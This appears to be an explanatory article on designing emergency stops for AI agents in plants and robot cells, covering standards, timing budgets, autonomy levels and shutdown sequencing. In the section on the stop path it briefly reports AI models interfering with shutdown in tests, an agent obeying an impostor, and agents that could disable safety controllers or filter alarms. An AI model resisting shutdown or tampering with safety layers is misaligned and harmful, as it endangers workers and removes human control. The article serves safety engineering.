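# Stopping AI agents that control physical processes: response times by level of autonomy

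## What it means to stop an AI agent in a plant

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a plant, those tools include commands to equipment, so the agent can open a valve, move a robot arm or raise a setpoint (the target value that a controller holds). Its mistakes can burn, crush or poison people, so someone needs a way to stop it before that happens.

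Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to a broad range of programmable devices that interact with the physical environment. Refineries, water works, and the cooling and fire systems of office blocks all run on OT. Emergency stops for such equipment are much older than AI agents, so this section starts with how they are engineered.

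### The layers of control

Engineers usually draw a plant's controls as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Level 0, at the bottom, contains the field devices, which are sensors such as thermometers and pressure gauges, and the valves and motors that act on the process. Level 1 contains the programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read the gauges and drive the valves. If the operator sets a tank to 60 °C, the controller opens and closes the steam valve to keep it there. Level 2 is the operator station, where a person uses screens and supervisory software to watch one line or unit and change its setpoints. Level 3 does the same for the whole site and stores its past data. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's ordinary business networks.

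Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and shutdown valves are separate from those used for normal control. It shuts the process down automatically when a measured value crosses a fixed threshold.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes AI already in use at most of these levels. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and large language models on the business networks, often with data exported from the plant. In nearly all of the guidance's examples, the AI reads data and gives advice, such as by spotting a failing pump or forecasting maintenance. The main exception is at level 1, where some newer controllers run small models for jobs such as balancing loads.

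To act, an agent needs write access, most likely at level 2 or 3, where it changes setpoints much as an operator would and the controllers below carry them out. Any limits programmed into those controllers then apply to the agent too. But an agent that can rewrite the controllers' own logic can remove those limits. CISA expects vendors to sell more devices with AI features for engineering and modifying control.

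### Stopping the agent and stopping the process

In a hypothetical case, an agent controls a tank of corrosive liquid with six cubic metres of room left. It misjudges the level and opens an inlet valve that delivers half a cubic metre a minute. It also places a command in the plant's scheduler to start the heater ten minutes later. A high-level alarm sounds at minute five, and at minute seven an operator presses a button that cancels the agent's access to the plant.

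The stop button prevents the agent from sending any more commands, but the valve stays open because the controller holds the last position it received. The scheduler starts the heater at minute ten, and the tank overflows at minute twelve.

The operator performed an agent stop, a human-triggered action that ends the agent's ability to send commands. This is what people usually mean by "kill switch". The tank needed a process stop, which brings the equipment to a safe state whatever the agent is doing. In this case, that meant closing the inlet and locking off the heater.

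The legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that an AI model only emits requests, and a conventional program with its own accounts and connections turns them into actions. Revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connections halts it regardless of what the model produces. But Perez observes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop must close each of them in turn.

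A process stop alone can also fail. If the operator closes the valve by hand but leaves the agent connected, the agent still has the goal of filling the tank. When it detects that the level isn't rising, it may send the open command again. The plant therefore needs both a process stop that takes effect before the tank overflows and an agent stop that keeps the agent from undoing it.

Someone must also decide how the plant will run after the agent is stopped. CISA advises owners to provide a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. It also warns that people who rely on an AI system may lose the skill to run the equipment without it, which would make the fallback weaker the longer the agent has worked well.

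The safe state differs from plant to plant and is not always "power off". A refinery or reactor may hold material that is under pressure or still reacting, and an abrupt halt can cause the very release it was meant to prevent. The alternative is what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, in which the plant shuts down in an order that engineers set in advance. In many plants, the shutdown valves move to their safe position when power or signal fails, but an agent's developer cannot assume this because it depends on what the designers chose for those valves.

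### What the machinery standards require

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the rules for the red emergency stop button on a machine. It defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine, without impairing other protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not itself restart the machine.

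Two further clauses matter for agents. The first requires the emergency stop to complement other safeguards, not replace them, so a plant cannot use the button to justify a weak guard or a missing automatic shutdown. The second requires a design in which the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider the effects of pressing it. If a process reacts badly to a sudden halt, engineers work out the safe order of steps beforehand and have one button trigger the whole sequence. ISO expressly allows a predetermined shutdown sequence and notes that brakes or magnetic chucks (which grip a workpiece by magnetism) may have to keep running during the stop.

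Each button also has a span of control, the part of the machinery that it stops, which by default is the whole machine. ISO allows designers to divide the span where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, provided that anyone at the button can tell what it covers. An agent complicates this because it may command several machines at once while a person stands beside one of them.

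How the machine comes to rest is the subject of a companion standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), or IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sorts stops into three categories, whose wording Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, relays to its customers:

| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts power to the motors and other actuators at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled | Off |
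| 1 | The machine brakes under control, using its power to do so, and the stop then cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On |

ISO lists stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. A category 2 stop keeps the machine still only while its controls hold it in place, so it offers little assurance when an agent is still sending commands to those controls.

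Both texts are current as of October 2026. ISO 13850 is in its third edition, which ISO has put under periodic review but not replaced. IEC 60204-1 is in its sixth edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2021, and the set of standards that IEC issued in July 2026 still contains that version. IEC is preparing a seventh edition, and the committee draft moved to the next drafting stage in February 2026.

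The emergency stop in these machinery standards is a process stop, and nothing in the clauses above ends an agent's access. Once someone resets the button, a start command can take effect again, and an agent that is still connected could send one within a second. The machinery rules therefore carry over to AI agents with one addition: resetting the equipment and restoring the agent's access should be separate decisions.

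### The time limit

A stop that works can still come too late. For a human-triggered stop to prevent harm, the following must hold:

**time to notice + time to decide and press + stop time < time to harm**

Time to notice runs from the wrong command or fault until a person knows that something is wrong. Time to decide and press runs from then until the person triggers the stop. Stop time runs from the trigger until the process reaches a safe state, so it includes delays in the button and network and the time the valve takes to move. Time to harm runs from the wrong command or fault until harm would occur if nobody intervened. The process industry uses a related measure, process safety time, which assumes that the plant's protective function does not act.

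If the operator in the tank example has a process stop that takes one minute, the inflow stops after eight minutes: five until the alarm, two for the operator to decide and one to close the valve. The tank would overflow at twelve minutes, so the margin is four minutes. If the agent opens two inlets of the same size, the tank fills twice as fast, so the alarm sounds after two and a half minutes and the tank would overflow at six. Deciding and closing the valve still take three minutes, so the inflow stops at five and a half minutes and the margin is thirty seconds. With three inlets, the tank overflows at four minutes, forty seconds before the inflow stops.

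Different people control each term. The plant's owner can shorten the time to notice with better alarms and more staff, but only within limits, since false alarms distract operators and add to their workload. CISA advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A slow drift is even harder to time because no single command is clearly wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose 2026 work on drifting agents Perez cites, built a simple monitor that flagged most violations three to four steps ahead. That lead is measured in steps rather than seconds, and an agent may take four steps before anyone notices the warning.

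Employers influence the time to decide through training, clear authority and the placement of the button. Designers underrate this term more easily than any other. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when a second person became trapped on the same escalator in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they show how much the time to decide can vary with identical equipment. Trained staff hesitate too. A Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

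Equipment designers are responsible for stop time, but physics limits how short they can make it. No rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, as Perez points out, but a regulator can set a speed limit or a minimum gap between trains so that they can stop in time.

The same reasoning applies to the time to harm, which depends partly on the permissions the agent is given. A cap on how far it may move a setpoint in one step, or on how many valves it may hold open, gives everyone else more time to act. If the plant's own controllers enforce a limit of one open inlet, the two faster versions of the tank accident cannot happen. Engineers should therefore calculate the time to harm for the worst command the agent has permission to send, since its usual commands are little help in predicting its worst one.

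### A ladder of autonomy

How long people take to notice and decide depends heavily on what they are doing when the fault occurs, and that depends on how much the agent may do alone. Published scales of autonomy differ in their number of steps and in their wording. For a plant, four steps capture most of what changes:

| Autonomy tier | What the agent may do | Where the person is | Effect on the time limit |
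|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend an action; it has no write access | At the controls, giving every command | The ordinary limits of a human-run plant apply |
| Act on approval | Send a command after a person accepts it | Checking each command beforehand | The check comes before the clock starts |
| Act under supervision | Send commands on its own | Watching, with a stop in reach | Noticing depends on sustained attention |
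| Act with a person on call | Send commands on its own, unwatched | Elsewhere, waiting for an alarm | Noticing includes the alarm, the call and the time to reach a stop |

At the second step, the operator should reject a bad command before it reaches the valve. In practice, people tend to defer to an automated system even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Approval also loses much of its value when an operator accepts many commands at once. Approving forty valve movements with one click in effect moves the agent up to supervised action for those forty movements.

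At the third step a person watches the agent, but this is less safe than it looks. Perez notes that vigilance declines when people monitor a process that rarely needs intervention, so the better the agent performs, the longer its supervisor may take to notice a failure. At the fourth step a person may need many minutes to reach a screen, so an agent can work at that step only where the process is slow to cause harm or automatic protection acts without human input.

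CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, which favours the two lower steps. It says more firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

### Why the stop path must not run through the agent

The stop path is everything between the trigger and the equipment: the button, the network, the logic, the permissions and the actuators. If the agent is part of that path, the stop works only if the agent is working. An operator who types "stop" into the agent's chat window is relying on software that may have crashed, be busy with a long task, or misread the message. All of these can happen without the agent intending to avoid being stopped. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, which show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would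 be in a working plant.

An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a stop relies on the agent's judgement of who is speaking, the agent may therefore fail to stop for its owner or may stop for an impostor.

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. In a plant, the agent's account should therefore have no rights over the stop logic, the alarm limits or the list of people who may press the stop button. The button should not send its signal through the agent's server, and the process stop should act on the valves directly or through a controller that the agent cannot reprogram. If the operator sees the tank only through the agent's summary, an error in the agent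 can both cause a fault and delay the alarm, so the reading from at least one level gauge should reach the screen without passing through the agent. Even a separate path can fail unnoticed, which is why process plants run periodic proof tests.

A safety instrumented system meets much of this description, but it too runs on software that someone can change. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers. An agent with write access to those controllers could reprogram them without breaking in.

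## A humanoid robot cell: a stop in about one second

Factories have stopped fixed robot arms safely for decades by cutting their power. A walking robot falls over when its power is cut, so it needs a different kind of stop. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a safety system around a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot with 29 joints, and gave a time for each step of its stop. The researchers work for Siemens, which makes the cell's controllers and radio equipment, so this is not an independent test of those products.

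The robot walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picks up a one-inch cube and puts it down. Its workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the edge, but one side is open for operators to enter. A light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, guards that side. When a person or the robot breaks a beam, the curtain signals a safety controller, which sends the robot a stop message by radio. An emergency stop button signals the same controller. After any stop, the robot stays halted until someone clears the opening or releases the button and then acknowledges the stop on an operator screen.

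An ordinary controller, not an AI agent, gives the robot its tasks. The stop would work the same way if an agent gave the tasks, provided the agent had no write access to the safety controller or the operator screen. With write access to the screen, the agent could acknowledge a stop and restart the robot itself.

The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues leave this function out of their safety case because they have not established how reliable or independent it is. A safety case should also leave out an agent's own obstacle avoidance until someone has established the same things about it.

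### The timing budget

Ding and colleagues divide the stop into six steps and label each step's time by its source. A specified time comes from a data sheet, a configured time is a setting the engineers chose, and a measured time comes from the running cell.

| Step | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Specified |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
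| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| The stop message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | Measured delay, configured limit |
| The robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured |

The longest times, including 39 ms for the radio link, add up to 1.12 seconds, which the researchers round to 1.1. The steps before the robot's own computer take at most 100 ms of that. A faster network would therefore save little time. Halving the radio delay would save about 20 ms, while the robot can take a full second to brake.

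The total of 1.1 seconds assumes that the radio message arrives normally. If it does not, the robot stops only when a timer runs out, which can take up to 192 ms, and the total rises to 1.27 seconds. This is the better worst-case figure because a person may walk in just as the link fails.

To time the last step, the researchers specified high-frame-rate video of the robot, synchronised with the logs from the safety controller and the robot. They could then match the moment when a beam broke or a message arrived to the frame in which the robot came to rest. They planned 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, such as a person entering while the robot walks or picks up the cube. For the mechanical stop, however, they report only a range of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. They do not report the number of trials or which scenario produced the slowest stop.

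The stopping time is expected to depend on where the robot is in its stride. It can brake quickly with both feet on the floor, but if one foot is in the air, it must first put that foot down where it can balance. An emergency stop has to allow for the slower case.

Buyers of fixed arms get much more detail about stopping. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* gives both figures for the company's arms at three speeds, three loads and three arm extensions. Ding and colleagues have left plotting the humanoid's stopping distance against its walking speed to a later study.

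### From seconds to metres

A stop time becomes useful to a designer once it is a distance. In ISO 13855, its standard on where to place safeguards, ISO defines the separation distance as the minimum between a protective device and the hazard zone. It must be long enough that a person who sets off the device cannot reach the hazard before the dangerous movement ends. Ding and colleagues use the formula from the edition of 2010:

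**S = K × T + C**

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. The standard sets K at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. C allows for how far a hand can pass through the beams before the curtain detects it. It equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

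A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects adds 0.13 metres, for a total of 1.89 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. If the robot may walk right up to the open edge, the curtain has to stand almost two metres outside it. If the radio link fails, the stop takes 1.27 seconds and the distance grows to about 2.2 metres.

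ISO replaced this edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

DDS replaces C and covers the ways a person can reach past the safeguard before it acts. Z is a further allowance for things like measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. The walking speed is unchanged, so only the allowances added to the 1.76 metres differ.

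Pilz adds that engineers who measure T should use the highest of ten measurements. That works well for a machine whose stopping time hardly varies. But if the stopping time varies at random, the eleventh stop has a one in eleven chance of being longer than all of the first ten. For a robot that takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, ten measurements are too few to find the worst case.

The older formula also assumes that the hazard is stationary, but a humanoid may be walking towards the person. Ding and colleagues therefore add the robot's speed to the person's. They limit the robot's route and speed but do not publish the speed. At an assumed robot speed of 0.5 m/s, the two approach each other at 2.1 m/s and close 2.31 metres in 1.1 seconds.

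They also give a more cautious formula for the robot's share, which multiplies the robot's speed by the whole response time and then adds its braking distance. This counts the braking twice, because the response time already includes it. If the robot slows steadily from 0.5 m/s over one second, the formula gives 0.80 metres, although the robot would advance only 0.30 metres.

The 2024 edition has a separate term, SM, for a moving hazard. SM is the same product of speed and time, minus the distance that braking saves, plus an allowance in case the machine is still speeding up while the controls react. Without that allowance, SM is 0.30 metres in this example. But SM applies only where acceleration and deceleration are known and constant, which they are not for a robot in mid-step. The double counting is a reasonable precaution until someone measures the robot's stopping distance properly.

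The ISO standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or what it calls gravity falls of the machine itself. The separation distance is therefore valid only if the robot stays on its feet. If it topples during the stop, it can hit someone standing at the calculated safe distance.

### What a hand-pressed button can protect against

In all these sums, the curtain triggers the stop automatically, reacting to a broken beam in 11 ms, so nobody has to notice the danger or decide anything. The cell's emergency stop button only supplements the curtain, as the machinery standards require.

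The time a person adds by triggering the stop depends on the situation. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and the arm moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. A reasonable figure for a slow response is two standard deviations above that average, or 1.42 seconds.

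In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues told nine men to hit a button whenever an arm moved past its target. The men took about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s, since a faster movement is easier to see. Moving the hand takes up only part of this time. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed twelve subjects from when they had noticed the fault and lifted their fingers. They reached the button in 0.11 to 0.17 seconds.

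Adding the humanoid's 1.1 seconds gives about 1.6 seconds from the first wrong movement to standstill for an average response, and 2.5 seconds for a slow one. An emergency stop button cannot prevent a blow from an arm that swings at 1 m/s towards a person half a metre away, because the arm arrives in half a second, before the average subject has pressed the button.

A stop button can help when the danger takes several seconds to develop, for example when the robot walks towards the wrong workstation or carries a part that is slipping from its grip. It can also end a situation that has already gone wrong, such as the robot pressing someone against the conveyor.

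The subjects in the pilot and in Collins's test also had practised, knew that faults would come and had little else to do. Someone who supervises a reliable robot all day will probably react more slowly. Drivers who must take over from automated vehicles have the same problem. Helander and colleagues add that pressure to keep the line moving can make an operator wait for stronger evidence of danger before pressing the button.

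Designers can also use the stopping time to calculate how fast the robot may move if a hand-pressed stop is to be in time. Sugimoto's experiment led to a limit of 14 cm/s for arms that a person is programming at close range. At that speed, an arm moves about 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and the programmer's face may be 20 to 30 cm away. The more common limit of 25 cm/s, which Helander and colleagues call arbitrary, would let the arm move 36 cm in the same time.

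By the same reasoning, the humanoid must approach at less than 0.4 m/s if a person one metre away responds slowly and the robot then takes 1.1 seconds to stop.

### When the radio link fails

A walking robot cannot trail a cable, so the last part of its stop path is a radio link, and radio messages get lost. The cell handles this with PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary networks. Each message has a sequence number and a checksum, which reveal missing or damaged messages, and the receiver runs a timer called a watchdog. If no valid message arrives before the timer runs out, the robot stops even without a stop command.

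Silence therefore has the same effect as a stop command. A remote kill switch for an AI agent often lacks this property because it sends a single command, which works only if it arrives. An agent would be much closer to the robot's design if its permission to act expired every few hundred milliseconds unless a separate system renewed it.

Ding and colleagues broke the link in four ways, three times each. They switched off the access point, disconnected the antenna, unplugged the wired connection behind it and halted the safety controller. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The researchers say these times match their budget, although the watchdog limit and the slowest mechanical stop add up to only 1.2 seconds.

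Twelve successful trials are encouraging but cannot rule out a serious problem. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still complete twelve trials without a fall about 7 percent of the time. All four methods also left the robot's own computer running. That computer runs the watchdog, so the trials do not show what happens if the computer freezes.

A shorter watchdog limit stops the robot sooner when the link fails, and every 100 ms saved takes 16 cm off the separation distance. But brief radio interference would then cause more spurious trips, or unneeded shutdowns. On most machines a spurious trip only wastes production time, but a humanoid also risks a fall each time it stops. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their cell trips needlessly. Their robot stays within range of one access point. A robot that moved between access points would probably need a longer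 limit, and so a longer separation distance.

### The fail-passive gap

Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. A conveyor stops, for example, and a fixed arm brakes to a standstill. For a humanoid in mid-stride, the safe state is a balanced stand, which needs power and working sensors and software for as long as anyone is nearby. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap.

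They locate it by comparing their cell with a standard Siemens emergency stop, in which two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. Siemens calculates 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the contactors and 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole chain, or about one every 136 million hours. In the humanoid cell, a radio receiver and the robot's balancing software replace the contactors. Nobody has established how often those fail dangerously, so nobody can calculate a dangerous failure rate for the whole stop, however good the light curtain and safety controller are.

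Stopping faster isn't always safer, because a robot that brakes too hard can lose its balance and cause an accident.

The researchers instead keep the robot powered and command it to stand still, using certified parts up to the point where the stop message leaves the safety controller. A software version of an industrial controller, installed on the robot's own computer, receives the message and passes the command to the balancing software. This gives the uncertified part a clear boundary but does not make it safe. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware that runs both the software controller and the balancing software, so an AI agent with administrator rights on it could interfere with both.

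For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot to walking speeds it can recover from, reducing how often it has to stop, and providing physical protection against falls. They do not claim that the complete system meets the highest level of machine safety, and they have not tested how well these measures work.

They also tentatively liken the robot's halt to stop category 1. Because the robot stays powered, its halt looks more like category 2, which ISO does not list for emergency stops. A robot that sat or knelt down before switching off would fit category 1 better.

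Existing standards give little guidance for humanoid robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. ISO's draft safety standard for actively balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, was still under committee review in mid-2026.

### Stops that depend on what the robot is doing

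Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also studied when a humanoid can still stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, they trained software to stop the same model of robot from almost any movement. It succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated stops. The success rate was above 94 percent at speeds below 2 m/s, but the software became much less reliable between 2 and 3 m/s.

On the real robot, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of five recorded motions, 30 times each. The stop failed 28 times for the hardest motion and one to three times for each of the three easiest, and even one failure in 30 is a poor record for an emergency stop. These figures overstate the failure rate for stops at random moments, but an emergency may well happen at the riskiest moment.

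Long and colleagues therefore added a check that estimates whether the robot can still stop on its feet. If it can't, the robot damps its joints and goes to the ground. In simulation, the check wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. It also rejected about one in ten of the stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would have gone to the ground unnecessarily in those cases.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that can trigger the stop early, before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot stop safely. The team tested it on a robot that takes objects from a conveyor cart. Most of the unsafe cases were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs were still, but its arms hit something on their way to the stop posture. On the real robot, the monitor detected 94 percent of the unsafe states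 but also raised a false alarm in 30 percent of the safe ones.

With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognised over 99 percent of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, the second of four levels for grading the reliability of a safety function. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, disagree. They write that a monitor trained on data does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate. Their position is stronger, because a high score in simulation does not measure how often the computer or its sensors fail. The monitor also performed worse in conditions that were absent from its training. When the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor, the share of unsafe states it recognised fell from 89 to 75 percent.

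An AI agent controlling such a robot should therefore have a limited choice of motions. Otherwise it could choose one from which no stop works, even with a perfect stop button. Engineers could test the stop at the worst moment of each motion and let the agent choose only from the motions that pass. The robot's controller would have to enforce that restriction, along with any speed limit.

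## Emergency shutdown in oil, gas and chemical plants

Many chemical plants, like walking robots, need power to stop safely, so they rely on what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown.

### Why the order matters

Suppose two liquids react in a stirred tank and give off heat. If someone cuts the power to the whole unit, the feed pumps stop, but so do the cooling pump and the stirrer. The liquid left in the tank gets hotter. Most reactions speed up with heat, so the temperature can climb ever faster until the tank bursts. A safe shutdown closes the feeds first and keeps the cooling and the stirrer running, on backup power if necessary. If the temperature rises anyway, the shutdown system adds a chemical that halts the reaction, or drains the tank into a larger one containing cold liquid.

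The shutdown sequence depends on the equipment. In a fired heater, oil flows through tubes above the burners and carries the heat away. The burners must go out before the oil stops flowing, or the tubes can overheat and split, spilling oil into the fire. Some stored chemicals need power to stay cold. When Hurricane Harvey flooded the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, in 2017, the plant lost refrigeration for its organic peroxides, which warmed, decomposed and burned.

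Even a single valve can close too fast. When liquid in a long pipe stops suddenly, its momentum produces a pressure wave known as water hammer. The rise in pressure is:

**Δp = ρ × c × Δv**

Here ρ is the density of the liquid, c is the speed of the pressure wave and Δv is the change in flow speed. Stopping water that moves at 2 m/s raises the pressure by 24 bar if the wave travels at 1,200 m/s. The full rise occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. This round trip takes five seconds in a 3 km pipe, so a valve that closes over 15 seconds causes a smaller surge. Designers often make valves close more slowly for this reason and accept the longer stop time.

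The shutdown sequence should run in the plant's own controllers or its safety system, where it can finish without the AI agent. If the agent carries out the steps itself and someone revokes its access after the second of five, the plant is left partly shut down.

### The layers between a fault and an accident

Plants use several layers of protection to keep a fault from causing an accident. If the normal controls fail to hold the pressure in a vessel, an alarm sounds and an operator can correct the fault. If the pressure keeps rising, the safety instrumented system closes the feed. If that fails, a relief valve opens. A relief valve is usually held shut by a spring, so it needs no power or software. However, it protects only against excess pressure, and it has to release the contents somewhere, such as to a flare.

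Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying. Suppose the controls fail once in ten years. Analysts commonly assume that an operator misses one alarm in ten. If the safety system fails on one demand in a hundred and the relief valve does the same, the vessel bursts with a frequency of:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year**

The estimate is once in a million years, but only if the layers fail independently. If an agent both causes the fault and filters the alarms, the operator's factor of 0.1 no longer applies, and the estimate becomes once in 100,000 years. If the agent can also switch off the safety system, it becomes once in 1,000 years.

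To protect this independence, US offshore rules prohibit control and safety devices in new production systems from sharing a sensing point, so a single blocked pressure tapping cannot make both read wrongly. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, an owner may not assume that the ordinary controls fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless those controls also meet the standard. The same limit should apply to an AI agent in the control layer, however well it has performed in trials.

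The alarm layer can weaken even when no AI agent is involved. *Equinor's Valemon and Martin Linge offshore assets audited by Havtil*, in Offshore magazine, reports that the Norwegian regulator Havtil audited the onshore control room that supports Equinor's Valemon field and found inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems and deficiencies in the monitoring of process safety functions.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals under 29 CFR 1910.119, which dates from its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The rule requires written procedures that state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, so that they carry it out in a safe and timely manner. The Environmental Protection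 Agency uses the same words in a parallel rule (reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures*). Neither rule sets a time limit in seconds, because a safe time for one process may be far too long for another.

On a plain reading, an owner who lets an agent run the unit must still name a person responsible for shutting it down. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* also requires employers to compile written safety information before they analyse a process's hazards, and to give employees access to the analysis. That analysis is a natural place to record the worst command an agent may send and how soon it would cause harm.

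### Fitting a shutdown into the process safety time

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its ordinary controls to the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The safety function has to finish within that time. Suppose the process safety time is 120 seconds. The sensor takes 5 seconds to register the change, the logic takes 1 second to process the reading, and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The total is 21 seconds, which seems to leave 99 seconds to spare.

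Most of that margin is used up before the system acts, because the safety function starts only when the measured value reaches a threshold called the trip point. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 10 bar and may burst at 16 bar, and the fault raises the pressure by 0.05 bar per second. With a trip point of 14 bar, the safety function starts 80 seconds after the fault, leaving 40 seconds. The response takes 21 seconds, so the pressure peaks at about 15 bar. With a trip point of 15 bar, only 20 seconds would remain and the valve would close one second too late.

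A common rule of thumb is to use no more than half of the available time. The 21-second response is one second over that limit when 40 seconds are available, although it is well within the limit for 120 seconds.

An agent can invalidate this calculation without touching the safety system. If it opens a second feed and the pressure rises twice as fast, the vessel reaches 14 bar after 40 seconds and 16 bar after 60. The safety function then has 20 seconds to act but needs 21, so the vessel may burst even though every part of the function works as designed. A controller limit of one open feed, like the limit on the tank's inlets, prevents this. Alternatively, a trip point of 13 bar would leave 30 seconds even with both feeds open, but would cause more shutdowns when the pressure fluctuates harmlessly.

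An operator has even less time. If the alarm sounds at 12 bar, the pressure reaches the trip point 40 seconds later with one feed open and 20 seconds later with two. Formal rules in the nuclear industry generally let designers count on an operator's action only if there is a margin of minutes. The automatic function has to protect this vessel, and the alarm at best gives the operator a chance to avoid a shutdown.

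### Closure times on US offshore platforms

Offshore oil and gas production is one of the few fields in which a government has set closure times for shutdown valves. In US federal waters, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) sets these times in 30 CFR Part 250, Subpart H, *Oil and Gas Production Safety Systems*. The times below are those in force in July 2026.

Some wells have their main valves on the platform, and others have them on the seabed and send oil up through a pipeline. Both kinds also have a safety valve inside the well, normally at least 100 feet below the sea floor. After someone triggers the platform's emergency shutdown, the valves must close within these limits:

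| Valve | Well with valves on the platform | Seabed well, control signals working | Seabed well, control signals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valve on the platform | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Main safety valve on the seabed | None | 5 minutes, or up to 20 with a resettable timer | 20 minutes |
| Safety valve inside the well | 2 minutes after the platform valve has closed | 20 minutes, or up to 60 with a resettable timer | 60 minutes |

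An operating company may follow different times for a seabed well if BSEE has approved them in the plan for that development. For a well on the platform, BSEE's local manager must approve any delay of more than two minutes for the deep valve.

Which valves must close also depends on where the problem is. If it is in the platform's processing equipment, only the valve where the pipeline reaches the platform must close. If the pressure in the pipeline is too high or too low, at least one seabed valve must also close within 2 minutes and 45 seconds. If a vessel drops a heavy object near a seabed well, the system must start closing that well's valves immediately.

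In *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), BSEE explains that the valve where the pipeline comes aboard closes first because it separates the people on the platform from the oil and gas in the pipeline. It must be within ten feet of the first point where workers can reach the pipe, so that it cuts off the flow upstream of a damaged area, and it must withstand fire for 30 minutes. A well producing 10,000 barrels a day delivers about five barrels in 45 seconds and about 140 in 20 minutes, so a slow valve on the platform could let a great deal of oil reach a fire.

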